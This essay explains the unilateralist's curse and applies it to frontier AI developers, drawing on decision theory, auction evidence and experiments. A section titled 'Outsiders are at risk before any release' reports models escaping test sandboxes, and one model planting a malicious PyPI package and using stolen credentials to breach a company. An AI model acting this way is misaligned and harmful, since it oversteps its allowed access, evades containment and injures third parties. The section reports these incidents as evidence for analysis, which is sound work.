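# The unilateralist's curse among AI developers

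## What is the unilateralist's curse, and which AI decisions can one developer take alone?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of groups to take risky steps too often when any one of many actors can take a step alone. The actor with the highest estimate of the step's value decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their main examples come from virology, nuclear weapons, journalism and geoengineering, so applying the idea to companies building AI needs a separate argument.

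They give a hypothetical example in which each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations has the technology to cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation studies the question separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that releasing the aerosols would do more good than harm and goes ahead. The earth's average temperature drops by almost 1°.

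The other example is a real one. In the middle of the nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two shipped from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide a touch of home and some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large stretches of farmland. This example fits less closely than the aerosols, since Bostrom and colleagues do not show that other landowners had considered importing rabbits and decided against it. But it does show that one person acting on his own opinion was enough to cause the damage.

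A step has a true value, meaning its actual net effect on the common good, but no actor knows it. Each actor has only an estimate, which may be too high or too low. If the step is harmful, actors who judge it correctly or underrate it will do nothing, and only an actor who overrates it enough to think it beneficial will act. One such actor is enough, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Mistakes about good steps do much less damage, because if a few actors underrate a good step, another will probably take it anyway.

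The unilateralist's curse doesn't require anyone to be greedy, malicious or biased. Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor cares only about the common good and is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. Putting more public-spirited people in charge would therefore not be enough to remove the problem. The group as a whole may even be very well informed. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, the pooled judgment of a large group tends towards the truth, provided its members err independently and are each right more often than not. But this doesn't help when nobody consults the pooled judgment. A similar problem in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and overpays. That bidder bears the cost of the mistake, whereas Austin's mistake harmed his neighbours.

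The curse is worse when more actors can take the step and when the step is permanent. If someone can reverse the step, Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder version in which people waste resources undoing mistakes, some harm may occur before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may repeatedly undo each other's actions. Visibility also matters, because people can't reverse or argue against a step they haven't heard about. The curse also occurs in reverse when any one actor can block a step, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome.

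### From training run to open weights

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, the five with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch also counts labs with fewer chips whose models compete worldwide, such as the leading Chinese ones. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a narrower test. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). A statute probably needs a numerical threshold, but this one measures the computation used in training rather than the model's capability,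 so a lab that reaches the same capability with less computation can fall outside it.

A new model starts with a training run, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer can then put the model to internal use before anyone outside has seen it. Staff test it, write code with it, and use it in research on the next model. In a limited release, the developer gives access to customers it has picked. After a general release, anyone can use the model, but it still runs on computers that the developer or its business partners control.

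With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. State of AI prefers "open-weight" as the precise term because the training data and code often stay secret. The last option is to publish a method for training a model or making one stronger, which other people can apply to their own models. Bostrom and colleagues noticed the same pair of options with gene drives, a technique for spreading altered genes through a wild population, where it is enough for one person to release the altered organism or publish the instructions for making it.

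| Step | Who could take it alone in late 2026 | Can the developer undo it? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | About five companies at the largest scale | Partly: it can delete the model, but its staff keep what they learned | Barely; they estimate from chips, power and spending |
| Internal use of a new model | About ten | It can stop, but cannot reverse harm already done outside | Rarely, and often months late |
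| Limited release | About ten | Yes, by withdrawing access | Partly; the chosen customers can |
| General release | About ten, seven of them at the top level | Yes, by withdrawing access | Yes |
| Publishing weights | About ten | No | Yes |
| Publishing a method | Far more than ten; anyone who knows it | No | Yes |

These counts are rough and change quickly. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored above 50 on a composite index of AI capability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By 17 July, SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai had joined them. Google is the seventh, because its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a later version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October. The cut-off of 50 is arbitrary, and only three labs scored 57 or higher in July. Still, the number of labs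 that can release a model of roughly leading quality tripled in the six weeks to 17 July, and the curse gets stronger as that number grows.

The count rises from seven to about ten if it includes the makers of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiMo models, which have open weights and are slightly behind the leaders. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and its *Leading AI companies* puts the lag in cyberattack and defence skills at six to seven months. Any lab in the group could publish its weights at any time, including the ones that never have. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice across developers and countries, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Each lab uses its own judgment, which is the situation Bostrom and colleagues had in mind.

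Nobody has a count for the last row, but there is reason to expect a large one. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed nuclear secrecy was worsening the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism themselves and published it. A method can therefore be disclosed by anyone able to work it out, as well as by those who first had it. An AI training method should be easier to disclose than a bomb design, because many researchers carry such methods from one employer to the next.

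### How alone is alone?

No developer needs a rival's permission for anything in the table. US law, which governs most of the largest developers, does not require a licence either. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a government review of unreleased frontier models, up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get access, but the Federation of American Scientists describes the review as voluntary. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the most important clause states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

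Ten days later the government stepped in anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client note, reports that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer on 12 June, after an export-control directive ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary exempted "certain trusted partners" from the directive for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, adds that the exemption covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the directive had also restricted some internal use. On the same day Dean Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), wrote that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Ball called the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank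 on the other side of American politics, reached much the same view in August.

They have a point about American releases. A US company that releases a new model in late 2026 knows that the government may pull it. Conner (2026) complained in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that officials had still not published the framework for these reviews. The Fable episode is also good evidence that a developer can reverse a general release, at least while the weights stay on servers it controls. But the check is loose. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 about two weeks after Ball wrote. The government was deciding who could use finished models, while companies still decided whether to train them. And no directive from Washington could have switched off Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July and which the investor Tunguz lists as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

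### Outsiders are at risk before any release

The decisions in the first two rows of the table can affect other organisations, even though they can look like a developer's private business. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier the company had described a separate case, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.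 Within days, Meta became the third major lab to disclose such a breach, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

The worst behaviour came from Claude Mythos 5. In a hacking exercise, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. It decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to create a PyPI account. It tried to find money for a phone number to register one, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.

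Anthropic at first put the incidents down mostly to operational failure. In September, it took a harsher view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had explained away strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It had also found a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed until August. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations affected, and neither had detected anything.

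MacCarthy and Beier (2026) conclude in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that rules about public releases come too late to prevent this kind of harm, and the incidents support that conclusion. The incidents are weaker evidence for the unilateralist's curse. Several labs ran similar tests and several had accidents, and there is no sign that one optimistic lab went ahead after others had considered such testing and declined. But the incidents do show that a developer's choices about an unreleased model can affect people who had no say in them. Without such effects, the decisions in the first two rows would not involve a common good.

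Other developers see little of this unless the company chooses to tell them. Under SB 53, large frontier developers send the state of California confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a rival considering the same step learns nothing from them.

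## How does the highest estimate come to decide?

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, any one of N actors can take a certain step. The step's true value, V*, is positive if the step would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error, d. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each actor follows the naive rule, which is to act whenever its own estimate is positive and ignore the evidence from the others' inaction.

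Suppose the step is harmful, so V* is below zero. An actor mistakes it for a good step if V* + d is above zero, which happens when the error is larger than −V*. (If V* is −1, the error has to be larger than 1.) The chance of avoiding that mistake is F(−V*), so the chance p that a given actor makes it is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

The step stays untaken only if all N actors avoid the mistake. Because their errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance P that at least one actor goes ahead is therefore

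P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

In one example, a step has a true value of −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. F(1) is 0.841, so each actor judges the step correctly 84% of the time.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts | Average size of the largest error |
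|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.87 |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the probability as "passing 50% for just four agents", which is a very slight rounding up.

The last column explains the middle one. Someone takes the step exactly when the largest of the N errors is above 1, so the other errors don't matter. With two actors, the largest error averages 0.56 and usually isn't enough to make a step worth −1 look good. With four, it averages just over 1, and the chance of action is about even.

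The largest error grows more slowly as actors are added, though, so the first few rivals make the most difference. According to the tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, going from one actor to two adds 0.56 to the largest error, going from ten to twenty adds 0.33, and going from 100 to 200 adds 0.24. In the worked example, going from two actors to six, as the number of leading labs did in the summer of 2026, would raise the chance of a mistaken step from 29% to about 65%. These percentages are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how large the labs' errors are, and labs that share evidence will not err independently.

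In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that P approaches 1 as the group grows, because a probability below 1 approaches zero when multiplied by itself repeatedly. The one exception is when errors have a maximum size and the step is bad by more than that maximum. Nobody will then mistake it for a good one, however many actors there are.

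The working paper also considers actors who lean towards caution. This bias helps, but a large enough group overcomes it. If everyone in the worked example underrated steps by half a unit on average, the chance of action would fall from 58% to 29% with five actors, but it would still be 75% with twenty.

### The most dangerous steps are the ones that look arguable

The same formula shows how the result changes with the true value of the step.

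| True value of the step | Chance that one actor alone takes it | Chance with five actors | Chance with twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| +0.5 | 69% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| +1 | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A group of five almost always takes a slightly harmful step, which does little damage, and almost never takes a step worth −3. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that someone acts. For five actors, it peaks at 0.58, when the true value is about −1. For twenty, it peaks at 1.14, when the true value is about −1.4. Larger groups therefore make mistakes more often and take worse steps.

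The curse can apply to catastrophic steps too, because the values in the table are measured relative to the typical size of an error. If a step would do a hundred units of harm and estimates of it are typically wrong by a hundred units, the formula gives the same result as for a step worth −1 with errors of one unit. A group is protected when the harm is obvious, but a step can be both terrible and hard to evaluate. The result also depends on the shape of the error distribution. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation as the bell curve makes very large errors more common, which raises the chance that at least one of five actors takes a step worth −3 from 0.7% to 3.5%.

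The same reasoning suggests that better evidence would partly remedy the problem. If the typical error in the worked example is halved, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead drops from 58% to 11%, just as it would if the harm were doubled.

A good step is more likely to be taken when there are more actors. A lone actor passes up a step worth +0.5 about 31% of the time, while five actors all pass it up only 0.3% of the time. Whether a group of naive actors does better or worse than a single one therefore depends on the mix of good and bad steps. Suppose half the steps are worth +1 and half −1. An actor who always knew the true values would gain 0.5 per step on average. One naive actor gains 0.34, five gain 0.21, ten gain 0.09 and twenty gain 0.02. With twenty actors, someone takes practically every step, good or bad, so their evaluations make almost no difference.

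The result reverses if good steps are common enough. With the same two values, five actors do better than one when more than about 73% of the steps are good. Someone who thinks nearly all AI releases are beneficial could therefore accept the mathematics and still not want fewer labs making the decision.

### Oil companies found the problem first

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), described the same effect in auctions in 1971. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, explains why they took up the question. Arco had won everything it bid on in one sale, was short of money for a couple of years afterwards, and wanted to avoid a repeat.

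Oil companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land or seabed. The oil is worth roughly the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is. Each company's experts estimate the tract's value, and the company bids somewhat less to leave room for profit. If every company bids 30% below its estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is probably too high, and the 30% may not cover the error.

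Capen, Clapp and Campbell pointed out that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high on average for the ones it wins. A later paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, used a formal model to show that the result holds much more generally. The result also applies directly to the unilateralist's curse. A lab could have an excellent overall record of judging steps and still be wrong about most of the ones only it took.

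The engineers had evidence that estimates varied widely. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports that the winning bids in a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler notes that this doesn't prove anyone behaved irrationally, since that depends on how the leases turned out.

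Thaler describes two attempts to find out, both using leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen looked at 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease, discounting future income at 12.5% a year. Sixty-two per cent of the leases produced nothing. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used different assumptions, including a discount rate of 5% after inflation, and found that the companies made money. But they also calculated what each of 18 major bidders would have earned if it had scaled all its bids up or down. Twelve would have done better by bidding less, and Texaco should have cut its bids to about 15% of what it offered.

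It is unclear whether the industry lost money, because the answer depends heavily on the discount rate. There is better evidence that many companies overbid. Thaler separates these two claims by distinguishing a strong form of the winner's curse, in which the winner pays more than the prize is worth, from a mild form, in which the prize is worth less than the winner estimated.

A classroom experiment shows the strong form more clearly, because the experimenters knew the true value. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) describes auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Thaler reports that the students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. As with the cautious actors in the worked example, a bias towards low estimates did not prevent the highest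 bid from being too high.

Each extra dollar of overestimation in an auction can raise the bid by most of a dollar, but in a unilateralist situation an overestimate does harm only if it turns a negative value into a positive estimate. An actor who thinks a step is worth 3 when it is really worth 1 will be disappointed, as in the mild form of the winner's curse, but was still right to take it.

Mistakes are also easier to notice in an auction. An oil company that overbids sees the loss in its own accounts, which led Arco to commission its study. An actor that takes a harmful step alone may bear only a small share of the harm, so it is less likely to notice the mistake and has less reason to look for it.

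### One person choosing among many options

The problem can arise with only one actor. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated by chance.

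If three options are all worth exactly zero and each is estimated with a standard normal error, the highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment from choosing that option. The largest error among three actors in a unilateralist situation also averages 0.85, because the calculation is the same.

The expected disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the decision-maker is then more likely to pick the best one. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had made their original figures too low. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. With a gap of two standard deviations, it is still 0.21, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

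The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before studying it. Suppose that the true values of options like these vary around an average m with variance t², and that errors have variance s². After seeing an estimate x, the best guess of the true value is

m + (x − m) × t² / (t² + s²).

If true values and errors vary equally, shrinking moves the estimate halfway back to the average. An option that looked two units better than average is probably one unit better. With three such options, the highest raw estimate is 1.20 on average, while the chosen option's true value is 0.60 on average. Shrinking lowers the forecast to 0.60 too, so the expected disappointment disappears.

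This is now a standard tool. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar Bayesian analysis that the post's author and a colleague published a year after Smith and Winkler. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a new version at Meta and found that it removed more of the bias than existing methods did.

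On its own, the same correction may have no effect on the unilateralist's curse. Suppose good and bad steps are equally common, so the prior average is zero. An actor with an estimate of +1 shrinks it to +0.5, which is still positive, and goes ahead. Every actor does what it would have done before, and P doesn't change. Smith and Winkler's decision-maker can see all the estimates and only needs to know how far to trust the best one. A unilateral actor sees only its own estimate, so it would also have to allow for what the others' inaction suggests about theirs, by requiring more than a barely positive estimate before acting.

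| Effect | What the highest estimate selects | Who pays for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | A bidder | The winning bidder |
| Optimizer's curse | An option | The decision-maker |
| Unilateralist's curse | An actor | Everyone the step affects, including those who declined to take it |

### The same actors do well when they vote

Condorcet's jury theorem starts from nearly identical assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion about large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If the voters err independently and share the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted towards the correct option, so with enough tosses that side almost always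 comes up more often.

The actors in the worked example satisfy these conditions, since each is right 84% of the time and they err independently. If five of them vote on the step worth −1, a majority wrongly approves it about 3% of the time. If each is free to act alone, someone takes it 58% of the time. With nine actors, the majority's error rate falls to 0.7%, while the chance that someone acts alone rises to 79%. The actors have the same information whether they vote or act alone, so the difference comes entirely from the decision rule.

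A majority favours the step exactly when the median estimate is positive. As the group grows, the median settles near the true value and the highest estimate moves away from it. Bostrom and colleagues describe Condorcet's theorem as a result about the average estimate, which is a little imprecise, since the theorem is about majority votes. Averaging would work even better here, because the average of five estimates is positive only 1.3% of the time.

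The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the theorem's conclusion of near-certainty as too strong for real groups, because people who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. The contrast with unilateral action is already large with five actors, so it doesn't depend on near-certainty.

The number of actors who must agree determines which estimate in the ranking decides the outcome. If one actor is enough, the highest estimate decides. If all five must agree, the lowest does, and the group then has a 58% chance of blocking a step worth +1, the same as its chance of taking a step worth −1 when one actor is enough. Requiring two actors to agree instead of one lowers the chance of taking the harmful step from 58% to 18%, and the group still misses the good one only 0.3% of the time.

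## Would developers who understood the curse avoid it?

Developers who understood the curse would avoid much of it, provided they could count on each other to reason the same way. The figures so far are based on the naive rule. A more careful developer can do better, even without communicating with the others, by estimating the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has declined to take it.

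An actor's choice changes the outcome only if all the others hold back, since otherwise someone else takes the step anyway. The actor therefore needs to plan only for the case in which its choice is decisive, or "pivotal" in the language of voting theory. In that case, the others' restraint is evidence against the step, because each of them studied it and was not persuaded. The actor can assume that the others have held back without observing whether they have. If the assumption is wrong, someone else will have acted and the actor's own choice won't matter.

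Sensible bidders for an oil tract work out what it would be worth if their own bid turned out to be the highest, and bid no more than that. Economists call this bid shading. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, recommends that actors similarly lower their estimate of a project's benefit if any one of them could start it alone, and raise it if any one of them could block it.

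### How high should the bar be?

Suppose that the true values of steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each actor's errors do too. Every actor uses the same cut-off, T, and acts only if its estimate is higher. At the best cut-off, an actor whose estimate is exactly T should be indifferent between acting and holding back, so T solves

E[V* | my estimate is T, all the others are below T] = 0,

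where E[ ] is the average true value in the cases described inside the brackets.

With two actors, the cut-off T is 0.54. An actor with that estimate who ignored its rival would shrink the estimate halfway towards the prior average of zero, as in the optimizer's curse, and value the step at 0.27. If the actor also assumed that its rival's estimate was lower, it would value the step at zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that T rises to 1 with four actors. The same equation gives 1.13 for five actors and about 1.5 for ten.

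Five naive actors take a step worth −1 in 58% of cases. With a cut-off of 1.13, they take it in 8%. The cut-off also makes them miss more good steps. They miss a step worth +1 about 5% of the time, while naive actors almost never do, and a step worth +0.5 about 22% of the time, compared with 0.3% for naive actors.

Anyone applying this method should be careful with the formula for the actor's updated belief in the 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues. It accounts for the actor being the most optimistic of N, but leaves out the actor's estimate. Among N equally good judges, each has a 1/N chance of being the most optimistic whether the step is good or bad, so the formula, taken literally, gives back the belief the actor started with. The paper calculates the cut-offs separately, and that calculation is correct.

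### Fifteen rational developers can do worse than one

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a simpler version in which each actor receives only a signal of "good" or "bad" about a step. It borrows its mathematics from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 study of juries, *Convicting the Innocent*. Half of all steps are good, and each actor's signal is right with probability p, independently of the others. Mistakes in either direction are equally bad, so an actor wants to act whenever it thinks the step is more than 50% likely to be good. The post's main example has 15 actors and a p of 75%.

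Under the naive rule, the group avoids a harmful step only if all 15 verdicts are right. The chance that someone takes it is 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%.

But rational actors wouldn't all follow the naive rule. Suppose 14 of them do, and the fifteenth gets a favourable verdict. Its choice matters only if the other 14 all hold back, which means that all 14 got unfavourable verdicts. With n actors, the chance that the step is good is then

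1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)),

which comes to about one in 1.6 million. The fifteenth actor should hold back too. Game theorists say that the naive rule is not an equilibrium, meaning that an actor who expects the others to follow it would do better by departing from it.

Never acting isn't an equilibrium either. If the other 14 would hold back whatever they found, their inaction is no evidence about the step. The fifteenth actor has only its own verdict, which is 75% likely to be right, so it should act on it.

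The post finds an equilibrium between these extremes. Actors with an unfavourable verdict hold back, and actors with a favourable one act with some probability r. The right r makes the others' inaction just discouraging enough to bring a favourable actor's confidence down to 50%:

p(1 − pr)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)r)^(n−1).

The left side is the chance, if the step is good, that this actor judges it favourably and all the others hold back. The right side is the same chance if the step is harmful. With 15 actors who each judge correctly 75% of the time, r is about 15%.

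| Who decides, and how | Chance of taking a harmful step | Chance of missing a good step |
|---|---|---|
| One actor, following its own verdict | 25% | 25% |
| Fifteen actors, naive rule | 98.7% | Almost zero |
| Fifteen actors, in equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| Fifteen actors, majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The equilibrium is much better than the naive rule but still poor, and the post calls rational unilateralists "rather lousy". Averaged over good and harmful steps, the 15 actors are wrong about 30% of the time. A single actor with a fifteenth of the evidence would be wrong 25% of the time. The 15 actors would still do far better by voting.

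Adding still more actors changes little. As their number grows without limit, the chance of taking a harmful step settles at about 42%, and the chance of missing a good one at about 19%. The actors' accuracy and the confidence they require before acting matter much more. With 60% accuracy, a very large group takes a harmful step 56% of the time and misses a good one 30% of the time. If the actors have 75% accuracy but want to be 70% sure before acting, the chance of taking a harmful step drops to 12%, but the chance of missing a good one rises to 69%.

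In one of the game's other equilibria, a single actor follows its own judgment and the other 14 hold back whatever they find. This gives the error rates in the top row of the table, but the actors would need some way to decide which one follows its own judgment.

No company would draw lots to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and the theory doesn't really require it to. Randomising is needed here only because the verdicts are so crude that every actor in favour has exactly the same evidence. When evidence varies in strength, actors can use a cut-off instead, so that those with the strongest evidence go ahead.

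### Do people reason this way?

The evidence is mixed. Experienced companies with money at stake have done fairly well, but people in experiments often ignore what their situation implies about what others know.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied a blocking case, in which a jury must be unanimous to convict, so any one juror can block a conviction. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, which is strong evidence of guilt, so a juror with private doubts may vote guilty anyway. In their model, this can make a larger jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

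Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the idea on juries of three and six people. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their private information pointed towards innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, when the theory predicted they would convict more. The assumption that jurors reason strategically but make random mistakes can explain both results. This is encouraging because it suggests that ordinary people can sometimes condition on being the deciding actor without being taught to.

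Oil companies provide the strongest evidence of rational behaviour. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied 1,260 offshore tracts that received bids in US government sales between 1954 and 1970. It compared the average value of all the tracts on which large companies bid a given amount with the average value of those they won at that price. The difference measures how much winning should lower a company's estimate of a tract's value. It averaged $6.13 million in 1982 dollars on tracts with more than six potential bidders and $2.73 million on tracts with fewer.

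The companies seem to have allowed for this. Most of the large ones bid only about a third of the average value of the tracts they won, and winning bidders' profit, before the cost of surveys and preparing bids, averaged $4.3 million per tract. The data were inconsistent with a model in which companies ignore what they can infer from winning. Hendricks and colleagues did find overbidding on the less competitive tracts, which they attribute to companies overestimating the tracts' value. Hendricks and Porter had judged the companies more harshly in earlier work with Boudreau.

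People in laboratory experiments do worse. In a game devised by Samuelson and Bazerman, a buyer bids for a company that is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its value. The bid succeeds only if it is at least the company's value to the seller, so a successful bid suggests that the company is worth less than the buyer would otherwise expect. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a version run by Holt and Sherman. When the seller's value could be anything from 1.50 to 6.00, the best bid was 3.00. A buyer who ignored what a successful bid implies would bid 3.56, and people bid even more.

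The same experiment included a version in which ignoring this information leads people to bid too little. The seller's value was between 0.50 and 1.00, and the best bid was 1.00, because a higher bid can buy better companies. A buyer who overlooks this and expects an average company at any price bids 0.81, and participants bid even less. A failure to think through what a successful bid implies can explain both results, but general overoptimism can't. The seller was simulated, so participants didn't have to guess how another human would reason.

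### Experiments on the curse itself

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers, and others had members of the public play games for money. In every experiment, everyone who could impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

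Lewis and colleagues found that people usually imposed events too often. Many went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that looked worthwhile. This effect was generally weaker, but it did reduce the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

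In one of the games, a group chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B. Each member gets a private tip, with a stated chance between 51% and 100% of being right, and must decide how reliable a tip in favour of B has to be before acting on it. *Unilateralist* (Baldava, 2025) simulates this game on a computer, with cut-offs fitted to the results of Lewis and colleagues. The fit is approximate, but the pattern is clear. In groups of three playing for one cent, people required a reliability of about 76%, close to the ideal of 75%. In groups of forty they required about 77%, when the ideal was 96%.

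If all forty players used a cut-off of 77%, someone would wrongly choose box B in about 90% of the rounds in which the prize was in box A. With the ideal cut-off, this would happen in about 5% of them. In Baldava's fit, raising the prize to a dollar makes people more cautious by about four percentage points. The resulting cut-off is slightly too cautious for three players and far from cautious enough for forty. People seem to respond to the stakes but hardly to the size of the group, although the right cut-off in this game depends on group size and not on the stakes.

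It is hard to say whether AI developers would behave more like the oil companies or the players with the boxes. Developers have skilled staff and plenty of time to think about a large decision. But the oil companies bid on hundreds of tracts and could learn from their losses. A developer makes far fewer such decisions, so it would probably have to adopt caution deliberately.

### What a developer would need to know

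A developer would have to know whether its decision is the last one before discounting its own estimate. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such safeguards, and gives future AI as an example. The warning applies in particular to large technology companies, which can release a product to so many people at once that a government may struggle to withdraw it. Publishing weights fits that description better than a general release, which the developer can still reverse.

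A developer also needs to know roughly how many rivals it has. It doesn't need the exact number, since doubling the group from five to ten raises the cut-off only from 1.13 to about 1.5. The rivals' accuracy matters as well. If their estimates were pure noise, their inaction would carry no information, and the cut-off would return to zero.

It is harder to know whether the rivals have considered the step at all. In the case with two actors, suppose there is an even chance that the other one never thought about it. Its inaction is then much weaker evidence against the step, and the right cut-off drops from 0.54 to 0.21. Oil companies had the same difficulty. Their scouts could see which rivals were surveying an area, but not which tracts those rivals had rejected. Companies even paid for surveys of tracts they had already rejected, to hide where they intended to bid. An AI developer can see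 that a rival has not published its weights, but it usually can't see whether the rival tested a new training method and decided it was too dangerous to disclose, or never came up with it.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the full calculation is practical, because people have limited powers of reasoning and the value of a real step can rarely be expressed as a single number. Their cut-offs also depend on every actor knowing that the others are using the same strategy. If one developer is careful and the other four follow the naive rule, the careful one should set its cut-off at about 3.3 instead of 1.13, since the other four would act on any positive estimate and their inaction is therefore strong evidence against the step. Even then, its caution would reduce the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 only from 58% to 50%, because any of the other four could still take it.

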